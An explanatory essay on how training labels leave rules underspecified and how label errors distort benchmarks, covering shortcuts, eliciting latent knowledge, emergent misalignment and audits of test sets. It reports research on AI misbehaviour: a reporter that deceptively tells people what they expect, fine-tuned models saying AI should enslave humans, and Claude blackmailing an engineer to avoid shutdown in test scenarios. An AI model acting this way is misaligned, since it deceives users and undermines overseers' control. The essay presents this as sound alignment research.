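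Researchers trained one standard image network on ImageNet 50 times. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated pictures, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones. A larger network, pretrained on many more pictures, was much more accurate overall, but its accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

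They also pretrained BERT five times and trained each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. Every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's scores. The researchers then had the models compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentences about a man or a woman. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So some models relied on gender stereotypes far more than others, even though their test scores were nearly the same.

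Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed from one another more on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Ten models for classifying skin conditions differed more on one skin type than chance would easily explain, but D'Amour and colleagues treat that result as exploratory. Chance could account for the variation on the other skin types they checked.

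### When the shortcut predicts the label better

Sometimes the unwanted rule has a lower loss than the intended one. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues in which a network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had used the ink to mark lesions they thought were cancerous.

Training favours the ink because using it lowers the loss. Suppose 20% of a group of similar-looking lesions are cancerous, and doctors have marked 60% of the cancerous ones and 10% of the others. A marked lesion then has a 60% chance of being cancerous, and an unmarked one has a 10% chance. A model that ignores the ink can do no better than predict 20% for every lesion, so its loss is higher. But if a clinic runs the model that uses ink before doctors have marked anything, it would predict 10% for every lesion, half the true risk. Training on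 photographs taken before the doctors marked the lesions would help, though changing the random seed wouldn't.

A famous example of a shortcut is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) deliberately trained it to make this mistake, using 20 photos in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. The paper then tested whether graduate students could spot the problem. Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier at first, and only three still did after seeing which parts of the pictures had determined its answers.

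The same paper has a less artificial example. A text classifier trained on newsgroup posts correctly classified 94.0% of test posts from the same collection but only 57.3% of a separate set of texts about religion. After the researchers removed many of the words that were useful only in the original collection, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the separate set.

### Reporting a fact or predicting a person's answer

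*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how different rules could fit the labels equally well in any model trained on people's answers. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after a complicated series of actions. People want to ask whether the diamond will really be there, since a thief could replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera.

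1. The predictor's calculations contain facts that the video doesn't show. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond because a thief has tampered with it, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. This is what "knowing" means in the argument.
2. People train another part, the *reporter*, to answer questions using those calculations. They supply the labels, so they use situations in which they are confident of the answer.
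3. At least two kinds of reporter could result. A *direct translator* finds the relevant fact in the predictor's calculations and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.
4. Wherever the person is right, both reporters give the same answer and have the same loss.
5. Wherever the person is wrong, only the human simulator matches the label.
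6. The labels therefore never favour the direct translator, and they sometimes favour the human simulator.

The two rules give different answers when a theft is too clever for people to detect. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. The forum could have the same problem if a language model internally represents a comment as sarcastic but most labellers would miss the sarcasm.

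Step 5 holds only for mistakes that the reporter can predict. Suppose labellers get 1% of the answers wrong, always by missing the same trick. A perfect human simulator could reach an average cross-entropy of zero, while a direct translator that couldn't tell where the labellers go wrong would have at least 0.056. If the 1% were random slips, neither reporter could predict them and the tie would remain. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because they consider the tie itself worrying enough.

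One objection is that their picture of the predictor is too simple. They assume that it reasons with a *Bayes net*, a diagram of how the probability of each fact depends on the others, but real neural networks are messier. They reply that a good training method should also work in this simple case, and that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier to train.

A more serious objection is that the argument shows that a human simulator could result, not that it would. The predictor has already worked out what happened, so translating that might be easier than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible and don't claim to know which reporter gradient descent would produce. They look for a method that works in the worst case because they fear that methods that work today could fail suddenly on more capable systems. Translation might also get harder as predictors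 represent the world less like we do, whereas simulating a person would not.

Better labels eliminate only some of the unintended rules. Someone who stages a trick can label it correctly even if an observer would be fooled. Such labels rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a more careful person who checks for every known trick.

The authors' organisation, the Alignment Research Center, then offered prizes for solutions. According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes. It also found a counterexample to each of the main families of proposals, including these:

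| Proposal | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same | The reporter uses the internal state like a dice roll, to pick one of the stories a person might believe |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | True answers contain useful information | The reporter encodes the information in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon |
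| Penalise big changes in the answers after small changes in the internal state | A human simulator's answer changes abruptly once a trick is too fast to see | A small internal change can stand for a big change in the world, like adding "not" to a sentence |
| Penalise reporters that use many parts of the predictor | The relevant fact may be in a few places, whereas simulating a person requires the video | Fewer parts are sometimes enough to work out what a person will believe |
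| Train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors | Simple predictors are easy to translate, and each later step is small | A predictor develops a new way of representing the world, and simulating a person is easier than translating it |

These counterexamples are thought experiments too, and several depend on extra pessimistic assumptions. They show that none of the proposed methods was guaranteed to work, but some might still work in practice.

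When Burns and colleagues added a weak teacher's answer to each question, the student model copied it, so a model can learn to predict the labeller rather than the truth when that is easy enough. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, deliberately trained Qwen3.6-27B, a recent language model, on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards it wrote wrong answers to new questions too. But when given a choice between answers, it still assigned the true one a higher probability, so the training had not erased its ability to tell true answers from false ones.

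The model may have lost some of this knowledge, though. The researchers also used a *probe*, a simple classifier meant to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. After the model's training, the probe was worse at separating the true answers from wrong ones like those in the training data. And since all the labels were wrong, the experiment doesn't test which reporter training would produce if more than one fit the labels equally well.

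### Training on insecure code

Labels can also leave open how widely a rule applies. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a chatbot to write insecure code made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They describe the experiment again, with new results, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

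Researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to selected questions unrelated to programming 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave such answers about 50% of the time after fine-tuning. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

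The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 6% on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The rate rose when the fine-tuned GPT-4o had to answer in a format that resembled code.

In a control experiment, the users explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security course. Training on the same code with these requests didn't produce similar misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the apparent intent behind the answer. Sabotaging a user who wanted working code fits a general rule of harming people, but giving a teacher the insecure examples they requested doesn't.

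The control did not work as expected in a later test. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both datasets. The versions trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational dataset. The effect is generally weaker in less capable models, so this finding doesn't refute the original result, but it makes the importance of intent less certain.

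### Why does the effect spread?

A popular explanation is that a language model learns from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of speaker, and that training on harmful examples strengthens its imitation of a malicious one. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found broad misalignment after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They split the model's internal activity into many components and looked for those that had grown stronger after the training. Artificially strengthening one of them, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their harmful answers.

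Nadaf found that such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. Removing it from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. But removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that the broad effect can be blocked separately.

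*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues against explaining models as if they were people. It focuses instead on how similar the training examples and test questions are in the model's internal representation. The effect is stronger on questions formatted like code, which supports this approach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also supports it, finding that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The two explanations are compatible, because similarity could determine where an imitated character appears.

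A model can become misaligned without training on harmful content. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made the mathematics answers in their training data more wrong, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 4% to over 60%. In their trivia data, the mildest errors were like placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most extreme were like saying it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. They argue that a model becomes more misaligned the more strongly its training answers contradict what it already treats as true.

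Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The scoring may explain part of the conflict, because they counted absurd answers as incoherent, and obviously wrong advice produced more absurd answers.

To test their explanation more directly, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model single false facts about current events in two ways. One set of training answers asserted the false fact, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. The descriptions caused less misalignment than the bare assertions for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those whose internal activity still favoured the true fact were the most misaligned. This is good evidence that the way an answer is presented matters, but weaker evidence about belief, because they measured belief here with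 the probe, which had disagreed with the multiple-choice probabilities in their other experiment.

Nearly all these studies used training answers written by language models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but model-written questions and answers based on the same documents did. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment after training on human data only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The risk is therefore probably lower than the headline figures suggest for a forum whose moderators write a few bad answers by hand.

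The effect may also be easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by training the model further on about 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave harmful behaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the original training data.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

Good examples can fit several rules, just as bad ones can. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied tests in which Anthropic's Claude models act as autonomous agents in a fictional story and can do something unethical to reach a goal. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Declining to blackmail people in stories like this fits both the rule "behave ethically" and the rule "behave well in this kind of story".

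The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests. They give the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
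| A larger set with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in one such audit, although its training examples looked much less like the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had also trained on dilemmas similar to the tests, hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

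Training on advice conversations reduced misbehaviour only to 19% unless Claude had first rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. The rewriting may have improved more than the reasons in the answers, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of those reasons. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

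Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and they tested them mainly on two sizes of Claude model. Their results suggest that the forum's chatbot would learn better from example answers that explain why "Nice work, genius" breaks the rule than from answers that only state that it does. A classifier trained on "insult" and "not an insult" gets no such explanations, so the forum has to narrow down the classifier's rule by choosing which comments to train it on.

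## How would anyone notice, if the test labels come from the same process?

The forum's test set comes from the same batch of labelled comments as its training set. If the labellers mistook banter in one dialect for insults, they did so about equally often in both sets. A model that copies this mistake therefore scores higher on those test comments than a model that avoids it.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments labelled yes or no, and 60 of the labels are wrong. A flawless model's answers match the other 940 labels, so it scores 94%. Another model repeats 30 of the wrong labels and makes mistakes on 20 correctly labelled comments. Its answers match 950 labels, so it scores 95% and looks better than the flawless model.

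| Model | Test score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 94% | 100% |
| Copies 30 errors, makes 20 of its own | 95% | 95% |
| Copies all 60 errors, makes 20 of its own | 98% | 92% |

In general, let $e$ be the share of test items with the wrong label, $c$ the share of those errors that the model copies, and $a$ the share of all items on which it makes a mistake of its own. For yes-or-no labels,

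$$\text{score} = 1 - e(1-c) - a, \qquad \text{true accuracy} = 1 - ec - a$$

The test score is higher than the true accuracy by $e(2c-1)$, where $e$ is the fraction of test labels that are wrong and $c$ is the fraction of those errors that the model copies. The score is too high if the model copies more than half of the errors and too low if it copies fewer. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 95% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 89% to 99%.

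A bigger test set from the same labellers would not help, because it would have the same share of wrong labels. Random errors do less harm here. If the 6% were random, the flawless model would still score 94%, but a model that is right 95% of the time would score about 90%, so the better model would rank higher.

### Wrong labels in ten well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) is the standard demonstration that test sets contain many errors, though it is now dated because the image networks it compared are from the 2010s. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched ten popular collections of images, text and sound. They had a model predict each item's label without having trained on that item. They used the predictions and the recorded labels to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that many items, starting with those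 where the model scored another label furthest above the recorded one.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged item, or at a sample of them in the two largest collections. They could choose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the recorded label, that label counted as an error. On average, the workers confirmed errors in 51% of the flagged items.

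The ten test sets averaged at least 3.3% wrong labels, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of doodles. In ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, at least 6% of the labels were wrong, or 2,916 pictures. Only 1,428 of those pictures had a clear correct alternative label. Many of the others showed several objects, which is to be expected because ImageNet's labellers judged one category at a time.

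Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image networks, but on the pictures with a clear correction, the order almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, came first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Some reversal is automatic, because a model can't match both the old label and the new one. A network related to ResNet-18 had also selected the labels to check and suggested alternatives, which may have favoured networks with predictions similar to its own. But the result also fits the idea that larger networks are better at learning labellers' consistent mistakes.

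Northcutt and colleagues investigated when this would affect a whole test by removing correctly labelled pictures at random, which raised the share of errors. Correctable errors initially made up 2.9% of the pictures. Once they reached 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company with messier data than ImageNet could therefore choose the worse of two models by trusting its test scores.

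### Audits of language-model tests

Recent audits have found much higher error rates in some of the hardest tests for language models. For MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, *Jais 3* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written and vetted by expert mathematicians. The June 2026 update corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the update raised all the models' scores but left them in a similar ranking.

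Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, also contained many errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. Eight language models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original question or answer was wrong.

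In tests of programming, the equivalent of a label is a set of automatic checks that a correct program should pass. Three experts independently reviewed each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks on which one of its models often failed. At least six engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a check that required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the task description did not mention.

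OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It has since withdrawn that advice because its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer test's tasks are broken too. Some of the checks let incomplete solutions pass, which makes scores too high.

The most detailed breakdown is in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for which physicists identified the cause of 308 apparent mistakes by language models on six tests. Faulty questions or reference answers caused 194 of them, and in another 95 the grading failed to recognise a correct answer. Only 19 were the models' own mistakes. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the two scores are not for the same questions, because the physicists excluded 86 of the original 202.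 On four of the six tests, they examined only questions that the model had failed every time, so they could not find questions where the model and the answer key made the same mistake.

In most of these audits, correcting the errors changed the models' scores more than their ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found the same for a difficult image test, where the correlation between the rankings before and after correction was 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). Rankings are less reliable when several models score close to the maximum. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a model picks the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. The best models score about 95% and are less than a point apart, so a few dozen wrong labels could decide which one comes first.

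Errors can also spread from one test to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some errors to older datasets whose items test makers had reused without checking the labels. It also finds that some reward models agree with wrong labels unusually often, which one would expect if their training data contained the same errors.

### What a score means when the model knows more

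For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, who also supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, though at first it seemed to have failed several of these. When the physicists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case the model's answer was right once they had corrected their mistake.

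A score on these test labels measures how often the model agrees with the people who wrote them. When models were much weaker than those people, nearly every disagreement was a model error, but with a more capable model, a disagreement is a reason to check both answers.

The physicists could do this because anyone with the right training can go through a calculation line by line. But some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems, so the check could have missed a mistake that both a tool and the tested model made, because nobody would have had a reason to look for it. This was probably rare, because the answers were numbers that are hard to guess.

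Judgements about which chatbot answer is better are harder to check. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for wrong labels in the test portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between answers. One AI system judged 191 labels to be wrong, but all three systems in the study agreed on only 38 of them. No people confirmed the result, and it may partly reflect a taste that AI systems share.

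A surprisingly high score can also be a warning. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that scores above 94% must be matching some of the wrong ones. OpenAI noticed something similar when GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the company had considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In its written reasoning for one task, the model recalled release notes about the exact detail that the hidden checks required, so part of its score reflected text it had seen before the test.

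Wrong labels also distort measures of calibration. If a model is 95% sure of a correct answer but the answer key is wrong, the model looks overconfident. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an answer key that listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, when the model had correctly answered eight. Correcting this error and several unfair gradings raised two models' accuracy by three and four points and made both look considerably better calibrated.

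### Agreement between labellers

Agreement between labellers measures only how consistent they are, though projects often report it as evidence that the labels are good. If all the labellers miss the sarcasm in a text, they will agree on the wrong label.

Low agreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate the labellers can be. Suppose each is right with probability $p$, and is at least as likely to be right when a colleague is. Two labellers are then both right with probability at least $p^2$. Since they agree whenever both are right, their rate of agreement $A$ is at least $p^2$, which means that

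$$p \le \sqrt{A}$$

If pairs of labellers agree on 81% of comments, they are right at most 90% of the time on average. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses a bound of this kind to show that a model can be more accurate than its labellers even when nobody knows the correct answers. Agreement doesn't set a minimum on accuracy, because labellers who agree on every comment could be wrong about all of them.

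Disagreement also limits the score a model can reach. If 60% of people call a comment an insult, and the test label comes from one person chosen at random, the best possible guess matches it 60% of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) calculates that a model has almost no chance of scoring above 80% on a test of at least 100 items like this, so such a test can't separate an expert from a novice.

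A model can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no information they lack. The labellers' agreement rate is therefore not the highest score a model can get, though people sometimes treat it that way. Two random people agree about the comment that 60% of people call an insult only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while a model that always answers "insult" matches one of them 60% of the time and a majority of three 65% of the time. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), pairs of people gave an image the same rating 57.6% of the time, and an automatic judge matched the consensus of four people 67.9% of the time.

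*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the ceiling better by comparing single labellers with everyone's combined answer, but warns that models may still exceed this estimate. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an older study of labelling phrases in sentences, treated a labeller's own score against the reference labels as the limit for any system trained on that person's work. This is roughly true for consistent mistakes, but a model can average out random ones.

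### Five ways to check

The forum needs some evidence that does not depend on the same labelling process. These five checks look for different errors.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh labels from experts who confer | Errors from haste or lack of knowledge | Errors that the experts share | About 13 times as long per label as crowdworkers, for ImageNet |
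| Test labels from a different question | Errors caused by the original wording | Errors that both questions produce | A second round of labelling |
| Outcomes observed later | A gap between the label and the intended target | Cases whose outcome nobody sees | Mainly the wait |
| Scoring against label distributions | False certainty about disputed items | A misreading that most labellers share | Dozens of labels per item |
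| Inspecting confident disagreements between model and label | Label errors that the model did not copy | Label errors that it copied | Low, since few items need review |

Northcutt and colleagues also had experts examine 1,934 ImageNet pictures. The search for errors had not flagged about half of them. At least two experts judged each picture, looking up unfamiliar categories online. They agreed on 77% of the pictures and met to settle the rest. Among the unflagged pictures, 16% had a label problem, which suggests that the true rate of label problems in ImageNet is closer to 20% than 6%. More than half of these pictures contained a second object that also deserved a label.

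The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on a picture, compared with 5 for the crowdworkers. At the experts' pace, it would take two moderators about 37 hours in total for both to judge the same 1,000 comments, before any discussion.

Discussion can correct an oversight, but it can also hide a real disagreement if the most confident person wins. Philippov and colleagues instead had three lexicographers work separately on 363 suspicious items. They changed a label only if at least two lexicographers chose the same new meaning, which happened 211 times. They removed another 56 items because all three chose different meanings or at least two could give no answer. The forum could have its experts answer alone first and confer afterwards, and keep both sets of answers. It should include people who know the dialects its labellers misread, or the new labels may repeat the old mistakes.

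One check is to test the model on labels that answer a different question from the training labels. In the experiments on judging rule violations, networks trained on feature reports predicted people's verdicts poorly, and a test that used only feature reports would have hidden this. The forum could train on "Does this comment contain an insult?" and test on moderators' answers to "Should we remove this comment?" A large gap between the model's scores on the two questions would show that the wording matters, but the forum would still have to decide which question is closer to its purpose. If the labellers and the moderators both miss sarcasm, there may be no gap.

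Labels can also be checked against later outcomes, which do not depend on anyone's reading of the comment. The hospital researchers used later illness as their check and found a problem that accurate predictions of cost had hidden. If the forum's rule exists to keep people from leaving, the forum could record whether the target of a comment stops posting in the next month. People leave for many other reasons, so the forum would need many comments to see a pattern, and comments that moderators delete at once would again have no outcome.

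When people are split on a comment, a test with one label per comment can mark a model wrong whichever answer it gives. Scoring the model's probabilities against the label distribution, the share of labellers who gave each answer, removes this penalty and shows when a model is always certain. The shares have to be fairly precise, though. With 25 labels for an evenly split comment, the recorded share is typically off by up to 10 percentage points, and halving that error takes 100 labels. And if 60% of the labellers mistake banter for an insult, a model that gives "insult" a probability of 0.6 still gets a perfect score.

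Checking the items where a model confidently disagrees with the label is usually the way to find wrong labels with the least effort. Philippov and colleagues selected 363 items because language models disagreed with their labels, and the lexicographers changed or removed 74% of them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* used a statistical method to flag suspicious items in several tests, and 81% of the flagged items were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

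This check can make a score more misleading. The model that copied 30 of the forum's 60 errors disagrees with 50 labels, 30 of which are wrong. A careful reviewer of those 50 comments would correct the 30 wrong labels, raising the model's score from 95%, which happened to be its true accuracy, to 98%. The flawless model would still score lower, at 97%, because the 30 copied errors would remain in the test labels.

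Philippov and colleagues acknowledge that their own corrections have this bias, since each one moved a label towards a meaning that at least one of their models favoured. They therefore checked whether models outside that group also improved. A model that never trained on the forum's labels would help in the same way, as long as it doesn't misclassify the same comments for other reasons.

Audits should also include items on which the model and the label agree, because an audit of the errors alone misses successes that depend on a wrong label. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that, on one set of pictures, corrected labels turned 26% of a model's errors into successes but also took away 13% of its successes, because the original label named something that was not in the picture. The model's score rose by just one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%.

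For the forum, this means checking a random sample of the agreements as well as the 50 disagreements. The 950 agreements contain the 30 copied errors, so a sample of 200 would include about six. Finding six errors is not enough to correct the test set, but if most of them are banter in the same dialect, the moderators will know to check other banter in that dialect next.
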